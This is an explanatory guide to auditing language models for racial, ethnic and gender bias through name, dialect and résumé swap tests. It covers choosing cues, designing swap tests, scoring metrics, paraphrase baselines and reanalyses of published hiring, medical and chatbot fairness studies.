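To signal race, a name has to be more common in one group, and readers have to recognize that. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with typically Black or white names and compared how many callbacks each set received. Weinberger explains that they chose the names using birth certificates and a survey of how people perceived each name. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way.

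Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked survey respondents what race they associated with various names. Names favored by highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, were less often seen as Black than names favored by less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. An experimenter who picks only the most recognizable names may therefore compare working-class Black applicants with middle-class white ones. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite further studies in which Black names led people to make assumptions about class and criminal records.

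An auditor can try to separate race from class by choosing Black and white names that suggest similar backgrounds. But if assumptions about poverty are part of how people perceive race, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann believe, matching the names removes some of the effect the auditor wanted to measure. They criticize researchers for making this choice without defending it. Reporting results for both matched and unmatched names would let readers see how much matching changes the measured bias.

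Names can carry other information too. They go in and out of fashion, so Caliskan and colleagues could use them to compare associations with young and old people. Abdullah X used surnames to signal social class in Chile. A name common abroad may suggest that the applicant is an immigrant, and an employer or a model might then treat them as less likely to speak good English or have the right to work. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any one name but does not remove associations that all the names share.

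A language model may interpret names differently from the people surveyed, so an auditor can ask the model being tested to guess the race, age and class of people with each name. A confident guess is evidence that the model associates the name with those traits. A refusal is less informative because the model may still have the association, as Abdullah X's surname test showed.

Weinberger notes that a name swap would fail if the employer could still infer the applicant's race from other parts of the résumé, such as a neighborhood or a college. If an auditor puts a typically white name on a résumé that lists a historically Black college, the name and the college suggest different races. A small swap effect might then only mean that the model gave the college more weight than the name.

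### The same content in two dialects

Dialect can signal a person's group without naming it. Around 1960, psychologists in Montreal developed the matched-guise technique, in which listeners heard the same bilingual people speak English and French and judged them as if they were different speakers. Because the speakers were the same, any difference in the ratings had to come from the language.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) adapted the technique for language models. The researchers gave models texts in AAE and in standardized American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race. The models' stereotypes of AAE speakers were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that experiments had recorded in people. The models also matched AAE speakers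 with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death.

When the same researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, the models gave much more positive descriptions. Training on human feedback widened the difference between these answers and those based on dialect. An audit that used only explicit labels could therefore have found little bias in these models. However, a model given only a few sentences must rely on dialect to answer, so the effect could be smaller in decisions based on a full application.

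The newest model in that study was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Törnberg's test of toxicity ratings suggests that dialect still affects newer models, but it does not show whether they would still assign AAE speakers worse jobs or harsher sentences.

A dialect effect also differs from an effect of race, since a model might react to informal spelling in any dialect. Adding informal texts in another dialect to the test would help separate these explanations.

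### What remains after the names are gone

Some employers remove names, gender and nationality from résumés before screening them. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could still infer applicants' demographics from the remaining text. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) then tested how much models could infer from the ordinary prose. They cite Tan and colleagues, who attributed such inferences mainly to the languages applicants list, which an employer could delete. Chen and Xiao therefore made every résumé list only English.

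Researchers wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, or 620 in all. One version had no ethnic or cultural cues. The other 30 used community involvement, activities and interests to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The cues had three levels of subtlety, with two wordings for each combination of background and level. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then guessed each applicant's background or answered that they could not tell.

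On average, the models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right with the most explicit cues, but their accuracy with the subtlest ones ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, so a test that used only obvious cues would have missed the differences between models. The average depends on the mix of cues Chen and Xiao wrote and does not estimate how often real résumés reveal someone's background.

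The same cues hardly affected the models' ratings. Any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Chen and Xiao stress that being able to infer someone's background does not show that it affects hiring decisions. This is Tschantz's distinction between being a proxy and serving as one. However, all the applicants met every mandatory requirement, and most models shortlisted everyone, so the experiment could have missed bias against borderline candidates.

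The results still suggest that deleting a few fields does not remove ethnicity from a résumé. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites Drage and Mackereth's argument that companies misunderstand race and gender when they claim to have removed them from hiring software. They argue that race and gender are systems of power that shape how employers see applicants, rather than attributes that can be removed. Even without that theory, removing ethnicity is difficult in practice. Community work and interests can reveal an applicant's background, but they can also be good reasons to hire someone, so deleting them all would remove useful information.

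### Cues and what comes with them

| Cue | What it represents | What may come with it |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Race, ethnicity or sex, as readers infer it | Class, age, foreign birth |
| Surname | Ethnicity or family origin | Class, foreign birth |
| Pronoun or title | Sex or gender | Marital status, with "Mrs" or "Miss" |
| Dialect | A way of writing that readers associate with a group | Region, education, informality |
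| Explicit label, such as "a Black woman" | The category itself | A hint that the text is a test, and more guarded answers |
| College or neighborhood | One element of race or class | Income, quality of schooling |
| Community work or interests | Involvement with a group | Skills, politics, religion |

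## Running a swap test

Once an auditor has chosen a cue, they can run the swap test. Economists developed the method to test employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. According to Gao and colleagues, résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%.

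Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger version in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. White names still had an advantage, which Gao and colleagues put at 1.6 points within the same employer. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.1 points.

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so experimenters usually vary the résumés and average over many applications. With a model, an auditor can send the same résumé under each name in separate requests. The difficult parts are making sure that nothing except the cue changes and scoring the answers fairly.

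### Choosing texts and swapping the cue

The auditor can use real texts, like those the system receives, or templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE". In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) used both to test classifiers that score comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. When they added swapped copies of comments to the training data to try to reduce bias, the average score gap between versions fell from 0.140 to 0.127 on real harmless comments but rose from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless templates.

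Real texts are usually a better guide than bare profiles to how a product will behave, and they can reveal effects that bare profiles would miss. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic hiring context, and interview rates favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

The swap rule specifies which words to change and what to replace them with. The simplest rule is a word list. Garg and colleagues used 50 identity terms, such as "gay", "straight" and "Muslim", and replaced every occurrence of one with another. Anyone can check what changed, but the new text may be ungrammatical or make no sense. For example, "her" sometimes has to become "his" and sometimes "him", and replacing only "Christians" in "Christians go to church" can give "Jews go to church". *Counterfactual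 Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) proposes changing several identity words at once, and notes that researchers had mostly tested earlier methods on short texts or texts with only one such word.

Templates avoid nonsense because their author can make sure every term fits. But they cover little of what people write, and the wording of the template can affect the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Haozhe An and others in which models' acceptance rates for applicants varied across 820 templates.

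An auditor can also ask a language model to rewrite each text for another group. The model can correct the grammar, change "church" to "synagogue" or put a whole message into another dialect. But when it rewrites a man's résumé as a woman's, it may also make the tone warmer or leave out a detail, and the test would also measure the effects of those changes.

Software can catch many of these faults by comparing the two versions word by word. Keita and colleagues ran this check on all 2,484 of their résumés and rejected any difference outside the cues they had inserted. For model-written rewrites, which change more words, people should also read a sample of pairs and judge whether both versions make sense and give the same information.

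Even a grammatical swap can change the right answer. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrated on comments that people had labeled harmless, and used only comments of ten tokens or fewer. A classifier they trained to give nearly equal scores to all swapped versions missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. In 27 of these, changing the group could reasonably have changed the label.

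### Names, order and settings

If a test uses only a few names, the result may depend on one unusual name. Keita and colleagues drew names from a separate pool for each combination of race and sex, which gave them 670 to 1,452 different full names per group. No full name appeared on more than 12 résumés. A long list does not help if all the names also signal something else, such as class.

The auditor should also send the requests in random order. If all the men's résumés go out on Monday and all the women's on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model could look like a sex difference. Keita and colleagues had to generate some groups' answers in later runs and marked those results so that readers could disregard them. If the model compares two applicants in one prompt, each applicant should appear first in half of the prompts.

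The prompt should match the one the employer uses, because small changes to it can alter the gap. Keita and colleagues asked models to estimate a salary for each applicant. They told the models to use the entire profile in one condition and only the name in another, although the models received the full profile both times. The gap between the estimates for men and women was larger under the second instruction in eight of ten cases, by $768 to $2,784. A prompt that draws attention to the name works as a stress test, but it can exaggerate the gap that would appear in ordinary use.

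Sampling settings should match real use too. Gao and colleagues used a temperature of zero, but Keita and colleagues point out that identical requests can still produce different answers at that setting. At higher temperatures, an auditor needs to collect several answers per version to estimate how often each answer occurs.

### Scoring the answers

Yes-or-no answers are easy to score, but other answers need scoring rules, which the auditor should write before seeing any results. When a model gave a salary range, Keita and colleagues took the midpoint. They treated refusals and phrases such as "at least $70,000" as missing, and compared two versions only if both had usable answers. Discarding the other pairs can hide a difference in refusals, so the auditor should report refusals separately.

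Bias is harder to measure in free text, but one option is to count certain kinds of words. Keita and colleagues counted adjectives that suggest warmth or assertiveness in the models' hiring recommendations. The men's and women's résumés already contained different adjectives, which the models often repeated, so the researchers removed the same words from both sets of recommendations. "Strong", for example, appeared only in the material added to men's résumés. Removing each résumé's own adjectives from its recommendation would have deleted "strong" from the men's recommendations but not the women's. To check the procedure, the researchers replaced every woman's recommendation with a copy of the man's and confirmed that the measured gap was exactly zero.

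A language model can also judge the answers. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used this method in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* to test whether OpenAI's models gave users stereotyped answers based on their names. At first they told the judge which answer went to a woman and which to a man. It labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often contradicted itself by doing so again when they swapped the groups.

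The researchers then hid which group had received each answer. The judge had to decide which would be a harmful stereotype: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, the reverse, or neither. Because judges can favor whichever answer comes first, the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The judge's ratings agreed closely with people's for gender but less closely for race, so its findings about race are less reliable.

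Even a perfect judge would find some stereotyped pairs by chance. Suppose users ask for "ECE" projects, and the chatbot takes this to mean early childhood education half the time and electrical and computer engineering the other half, whoever is asking. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering. In another 25%, it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the second rate from the first:

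net score = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

Here the net score is zero. If women got education 60% of the time and men 40%, the two rates would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The net score would then be 20 points, which is also the difference between 60% and 40%.

### Absolute and signed gaps

Garg and colleagues measure bias with the counterfactual token fairness gap. If f(x) is the classifier's score for text x, the gap for one pair is:

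|f(x with group a) − f(x with group b)|

The vertical bars mean the gap is never negative. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, for a gap of 0.96. To get a single number for a set of texts, Garg and colleagues average the gaps over all possible swaps in each text, then average those results over all the texts.

The swap effect leaves out the bars:

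average of [f(x with group a) − f(x with group b)]

Suppose a classifier scores two comments 0.2 higher when they mention women than when they mention men. A second classifier scores one of the comments 0.2 higher and the other 0.2 lower. Both have an average absolute gap of 0.2, but the first has a swap effect of 0.2 against women and the second has a swap effect of zero. The absolute gap doesn't show whether either group loses overall, or which one. Random noise in either direction also makes the absolute gap larger.

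An auditor testing 50 identity terms should report the average score for each term, because a single signed average would not mean much. For example, Garg and colleagues report that the same classifier scored "Some people are Muslim" at 0.46, "Some people are Jewish" at 0.28 and "Some people are Christian" at 0.04.

### Fourteen models screening résumés

Gao and colleagues closely followed Kline and colleagues' design. They took about 6,000 real ads for entry-level jobs in the US and created four pairs of candidates for each. They drew the names at random from the lists used in the two hiring experiments.

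Most of the 24,024 pairs got the same answer for both names, so only the remaining pairs show which race a model favored. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443.

swap effect = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

flip rate = (953 + 443) / 24,024 = 5.8%

If race made no difference, each of these 1,396 split pairs would be equally likely to favor either name. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for chance to explain:

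(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 186 is overwhelming evidence of a difference.

Analyzing the data in pairs also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the gap is about 0.15 points, compared with 0.26 if the auditor treated the Black and White profiles as unrelated samples. An unpaired test would need almost three times as many profiles for the same precision. But the four pairs for each job ad are not fully independent, because a model may respond to them similarly. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling whole ads, and obtained a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

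In the table, positive gaps favor White names and negative gaps favor Black names.

| Model | Answered yes | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
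| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) |
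| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favored Black names, and the other four had no clear gap. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would have a 51% chance of producing at least one false positive even if no model had a real gap. After correcting for this, Gao and colleagues no longer count the small gaps for Gemini and Grok as significant, but the other seven remain significant.

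Names can affect decisions even when the gap is near zero. For gpt-oss-120b, the two names in a pair got different answers 11.7% of the time, but the differences almost canceled out. Some of these differences may be noise, and others may be reactions to particular names.

The 2.12-point gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is also hard to compare with the gaps for human employers. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study called back few applicants, so a gap of 3.2 points made White applicants' chances of a callback 50% higher than Black applicants'. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was yes for 91% of candidates, so its gap hardly changed the chance of a yes. The relative difference was larger for rejections, which rose from roughly 8% for White names to 10% for Black names.

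Gao and colleagues also tested thirteen of the models for sex bias, with 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favored women, by 0.18 points (Gemma 4) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). The yes rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 13% of candidates in the race test to 45% in this one, even though the job ads and prompt were the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain the jump, so that model's results deserve some caution.

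They suggest that changes in how developers train models after the models first learn from text may have reversed the bias. That is plausible, but only one model in the comparison came before those changes, and they did not vary the training. They also turned off hidden reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini, so an employer who leaves it on could get different results.

### Salaries and combined cues

In another study, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, Jiafu An and others had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. Keita and colleagues report that the model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. A single average for each race would have hidden the difference between Black women and Black men, so an auditor should report results for each combination of race and sex.

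Keita and colleagues' own experiment covers a later stage of hiring. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They gave every version to five models, prompting each model once to act as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, all five models estimated higher average salaries for men when instructed to use the whole profile. The gaps ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average.

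But these versions differed in their adjectives as well as their names, titles and pronouns. The men's résumés had adjectives such as "decisive", while the women's had adjectives such as "empathetic". To separate the effect of the names from that of the descriptions, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined each kind of name with each kind of description. They tested four models, because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

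| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns: recruiter | Male-typed description: recruiter | Man's name, title and pronouns: senior expert | Male-typed description: senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | −0.19%* | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45%* | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47%* | +2.85% |

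The descriptions mattered in all eight cases, but the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in only four. For GPT-4o mini, the descriptions could account for the whole gap. If real women and men describe themselves in these ways, both effects could influence their pay, but an auditor would be wrong to report the combined gap as the effect of a name.

The results for race are less clear. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicants' groups, the models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time. They identified the White versions as White in only 8% of cases, and mostly answered that they could not tell. A difference between the Black and White versions may therefore partly reflect whether a résumé signals any particular group.

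The result of a swap test can also depend on which output is measured. A DeepSeek model favored women by 2.12 points in Gao and colleagues' callback test, but here a DeepSeek model in the recruiter role estimated higher salaries under men's names. The prompts and possibly the model versions differed, so the two results do not conflict. An employer that uses a model for both callbacks and salary estimates needs to test both.

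### User names in chatbots

People also tell chatbots their names when asking for help. When Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI ran their study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, often because its memory feature had stored it. The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT users and generated new answers under different names. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

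They found no significant differences in response quality, such as accuracy or clarity, between men's and women's names or between races. In a random sample of prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model, but this average hides larger effects in particular tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5-turbo had a rate above 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name.

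Eloundou and colleagues also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterward. Because this test follows the same models through training, it is more direct evidence than Gao and colleagues' comparison of model generations that later training can reduce bias. Outsiders cannot repeat the study on the private chats, but Eloundou and colleagues published instructions for running similar tests with other prompts.

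OpenAI has since made the method a routine test. Its safety report on GPT-5.5 includes a first-person fairness evaluation, and its 2026 report on GPT-5.6 describes the current version. The user gives a typically male or female name, then makes a request, such as asking for a fairytale. GPT-4o judges the answers to more than 600 prompts. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced especially biased answers from GPT-4o mini, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use.

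That estimate may be too low for newer models. If a new model were as biased as GPT-4o mini but on different prompts, it would score better on a set chosen for GPT-4o mini's failures. Dividing by ten also assumes that the chosen prompts are still ten times as likely as ordinary ones to produce biased answers. A random sample of recent chats would avoid both problems, though it would need to be much larger.

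### How far a clean result reaches

If a well-run test finds no swap effect, the auditor can conclude that this cue had little average effect on this output, in these texts and under these settings. How little depends on the sample size. For GPT-5.4 mini, Gao and colleagues' interval excludes a gap of more than about half a point in either direction. With the same flip rate and only 100 pairs, the margin of error would be more than five points. An auditor can estimate the number of pairs needed from:

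pairs ≈ flip rate × (1.96 / margin of error)²

With a flip rate of 7.4%, a margin of one point requires about 2,800 pairs.

A model that shows no gap on one set of cues may still show one on others. Garg and colleagues built a classifier that replaced 35 identity terms with the same neutral marker before scoring a comment, so its gap on those terms was exactly zero. On terms outside the list, its gap was 0.090, almost the same as the original classifier's 0.091.

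The result may also depend on the applicants' qualifications. Suppose a Black name lowers the chance of a yes by 20 percentage points for borderline candidates and has no effect on anyone else. If 5% of the test résumés are borderline, the average effect of swapping names is one point, which a small test could easily miss. For an employer with 40% borderline applicants, the effect would be eight points. An auditor who knows the employer's applicants can choose test résumés with a similar mix of qualifications.

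A recruiter usually acts on the model's output, and may be biased too. A model that ignores names could produce a racially balanced shortlist, and the recruiter could still call back more of the White candidates. A recruiter might also correct a biased recommendation or ignore the salary estimate. To measure the effect on applicants, researchers would have to randomize the names, show recruiters the model's output and record whom they contact.

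## Separating a group effect from noise and from the test's design

A swap test can also show an effect that has little to do with the group. Language models change some of their answers after almost any edit, and how an auditor asks the question can affect them as much as the name on the résumé.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of swapping gendered words with the effect of paraphrasing, using 919 medical exam questions. Each question described a patient and asked about a diagnosis, and the researchers left out questions where the patient's sex was medically relevant. When they swapped all the gendered words, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the patient's sex alone, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The gap is about seven questions, which chance could easily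 explain, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of serious gender bias. A larger version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant, but much smaller than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

### One attribute, many possible edits

Researchers who run an experiment usually assume that every version of a treatment has the same effect. Statisticians call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance. In a trial of exercise, for example, some people might swim and others lift weights. If the two affect health differently, "the effect of exercise" has no single value, because it depends on how many people did each.

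An auditor can change a patient's sex in a text in many ways, such as replacing "man" with "woman", changing the pronouns or changing the first name. Each edit also alters the grammar and how common the words are, which may affect the model's output. Yang and colleagues therefore call every swap a compound treatment, because it changes both the attribute and the words that express it.

Researchers can make a narrower claim, such as that a particular name lowers scores, or express the attribute in several ways and check whether the effect stays the same. Yang and colleagues instead compare the effect of swapping the attribute with that of baseline edits, which change the wording but not the meaning.

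### Choosing a baseline edit

A baseline paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the group swap it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. A gender swap often changes only a few percent of the tokens, so it would look harmless compared with a heavy paraphrase. They therefore had GPT-5.2 paraphrase each text up to 50 times, until it had changed nearly the same share of tokens as the swap. For one swap that changed a single token, the matching paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one.

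Running the identical prompt several times is a weaker check because it measures how much the answers vary at random, but not how much they change when the wording does. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which had language models answer surveys in place of people, used repeated runs to estimate this random variation. With 100 respondents, random variation would produce an average standardized effect of about 0.09 even if the swap did nothing.

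The type of rewording also affects bias scores. *Lost in Translation* (2026) compared ways of rewording the same 92 test items. Translating them into another language and back changed the scores about four to six times as much as having a language model rewrite them. An auditor should therefore publish examples of the baseline edits and preferably try more than one kind.

For a name swap, the closest baseline may be a swap within the same group, such as "Brad" for "Greg", which shows how much the model's output changes when the name changes but the group does not.

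### What each metric detects

Suppose a swap lowers the probability of a "yes" from 95% to 85%. The flip rate misses this change, because "yes" is still the more likely answer. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) detects it by comparing the full sets of probabilities before and after the edit:

JSD = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

P contains the probabilities before the edit, Q contains those after it, and M is their average. KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P / M) over the possible answers. The result here is 0.02, on a scale where 0 means the probabilities are identical and 1 means they do not overlap.

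Like an absolute gap, JSD does not show which group gains. For that, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression:

change in log-odds = β × d + error

The log-odds of a "yes" are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. They fall from 2.9 to 1.7 in this example. The value of d is +1 when the edit turns a man into a woman and −1 when it turns a woman into a man, so a negative β means the model favors men. If the number of edits is the same in each direction, β is the average of d × the change.

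The signs also cancel some of the effects of clumsy wording. If every swap lowers the log-odds by 0.3, whether it turns a man into a woman or the reverse, β is zero. But JSD and the regression both need the model's probabilities, which the auditor has to estimate from many sampled answers if the company does not expose them.

### Four reanalyses

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared how four language models and 36 medical students decided whether patients should manage at home, visit a clinic or get further resources such as lab tests. The researchers varied the patient's gender and writing style, for example by adding "maybe" or "wow", and concluded that these edits influenced the models more than the students.

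The evidence for instability was mutual information, which measures how well the answer before an edit predicts the answer after it. But mutual information also depends on how much the answers vary. A model that answered "yes" to every case would be perfectly stable, yet its mutual information would be zero because there would be no variation to predict. The models in this study hardly ever recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended further resources, so low mutual information does not show that they were unstable.

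Yang and colleagues gave 100 of the cases to two Llama 3.1 models and added matched paraphrases. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five metrics and two models. They applied a Bonferroni correction within groups of 12 tests, dividing the usual 5% threshold by 12. Only five tests met the corrected threshold, all involving the smaller model and the edit that added expressive language. None involved gender. Even those five may overstate the effect, because some of the expressive edits changed the text much more than the paraphrases did.

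Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced significantly more change than rerunning the original prompt, but only 2 of those 14 also produced significantly more change than paraphrasing it. Some of that drop may be because the two comparisons used different statistics.

Q-Pain is a set of 50 cases about whether to give patients pain medication. In an earlier study, GPT-2 Large, an old model, was especially likely to deny medication to Asian men. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found five significant differences in 28 comparisons between groups. For four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect on the probability of denial. That makes race a less certain explanation, although general sensitivity to wording does not explain why three of the five differences went against Asian men.

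DiscrimEval has 70 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person. Its creators had reported discrimination by Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues used it to test the two Llama models, comparing answers about a 60-year-old white man with answers about 14 profiles that differed in gender, race or age. In the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.00, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Yet none of the 14 changes affected the answers significantly more than a matched paraphrase did.

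The same researchers did find gender bias in the biography dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues built. They asked two Qwen3 models to identify the profession in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the subject of a biography from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. But in the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. A shift of 0.5 would lower a 50% probability to 38%, but the models were usually too confident for it to change the answer. The bias could matter more in a task with many borderline cases, or in a product that ranks people by their probabilities.

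### When a paraphrase is the wrong comparison

Yang and colleagues tested the biographies for a shift in one direction, but for DiscrimEval they tested only whether changing the person moved the answers in any direction further than a paraphrase did.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of saying "yes" in each of 100 scenarios. A paraphrase raises that chance in half of them and lowers it in the rest, while a change of race raises it in all of them.

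| | Paraphrase | Change of race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" after the edit | 73% in 50 scenarios, 27% in the other 50 | 73% in all 100 |
| Average JSD | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average change in log-odds | 0 | +1 |

A test based on JSD would find no difference between the two edits, even though one of them consistently helps, so the DiscrimEval result does not rule out a consistent preference. An auditor could test for one by comparing the average signed shift with the one after paraphrasing. In the larger Llama model, the average shifts for Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American people were all positive, from 0.69 to 1.00. But all four comparisons used the same description of a white man, so an unusual response to that description could also produce this pattern.

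Yang and colleagues caution that an attribute may have an effect when it fails to beat the baseline. Even a careful paraphrase can change the emphasis of a medical case, which gives the model a good reason to change its answer. This makes the baseline too large and a real effect harder to detect. Their medical datasets were also small.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Even with a suitable baseline, the result can depend on the format of the question. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical costs or education, using names to signal race and gender. When the models rated requests singly from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White ones, while Black claimants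 showed no clear difference. The models seemed to favor Asian claimants in one format and penalize them in the other, though both effects were tiny.

Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among claimants. In transparent prompts, the requests were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised prompts, each claimant had a different story, and Lukk rotated the names among the stories to keep race separate from need. The average racial gap was $36 in the transparent prompts and $121 in the disguised ones.

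Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate bias. However, these figures are averages of absolute gaps, which random variation makes larger. A model that always splits the money equally has no random variation, so some of the increase could be noise.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. Three domains, three formats and four group comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian against White, and women against men) gave 36 planned contrasts. None was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

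Their main test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the Black–White difference in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. They found no reversal. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher, about half the advantage Lukk found, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The advantage in lending was similar, at 0.045 points. These results are consistent with a small preference for Black applicants but are too weak to establish one after correction for 36 tests.

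### Making a null result informative

A test may find no effect because it is not sensitive enough. Yang and colleagues checked their method with a positive control, a change that should have a large effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" This changed 87% of one Llama model's answers and 96% of the other's. As a negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. This had almost no effect. These controls show that the method works in extreme cases, but not that it can detect a slight preference.

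Vohra and Ravikiran used a more demanding positive control. They planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The estimates were close to the planted sizes, but the intervals for the two smallest disparities, which are about the size of the effects in dispute, include zero.

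The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect larger than a margin chosen in advance. To pass, the whole 90% interval has to fall inside the margin. For ratings in hiring, the margin was Lukk's 0.09 points, and the data ruled out a Black–White difference above 0.084. For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions. The original sample was too small, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected 3,000 more rankings of four applicants each. The combined data ruled out a Black–White difference above 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, the smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed.

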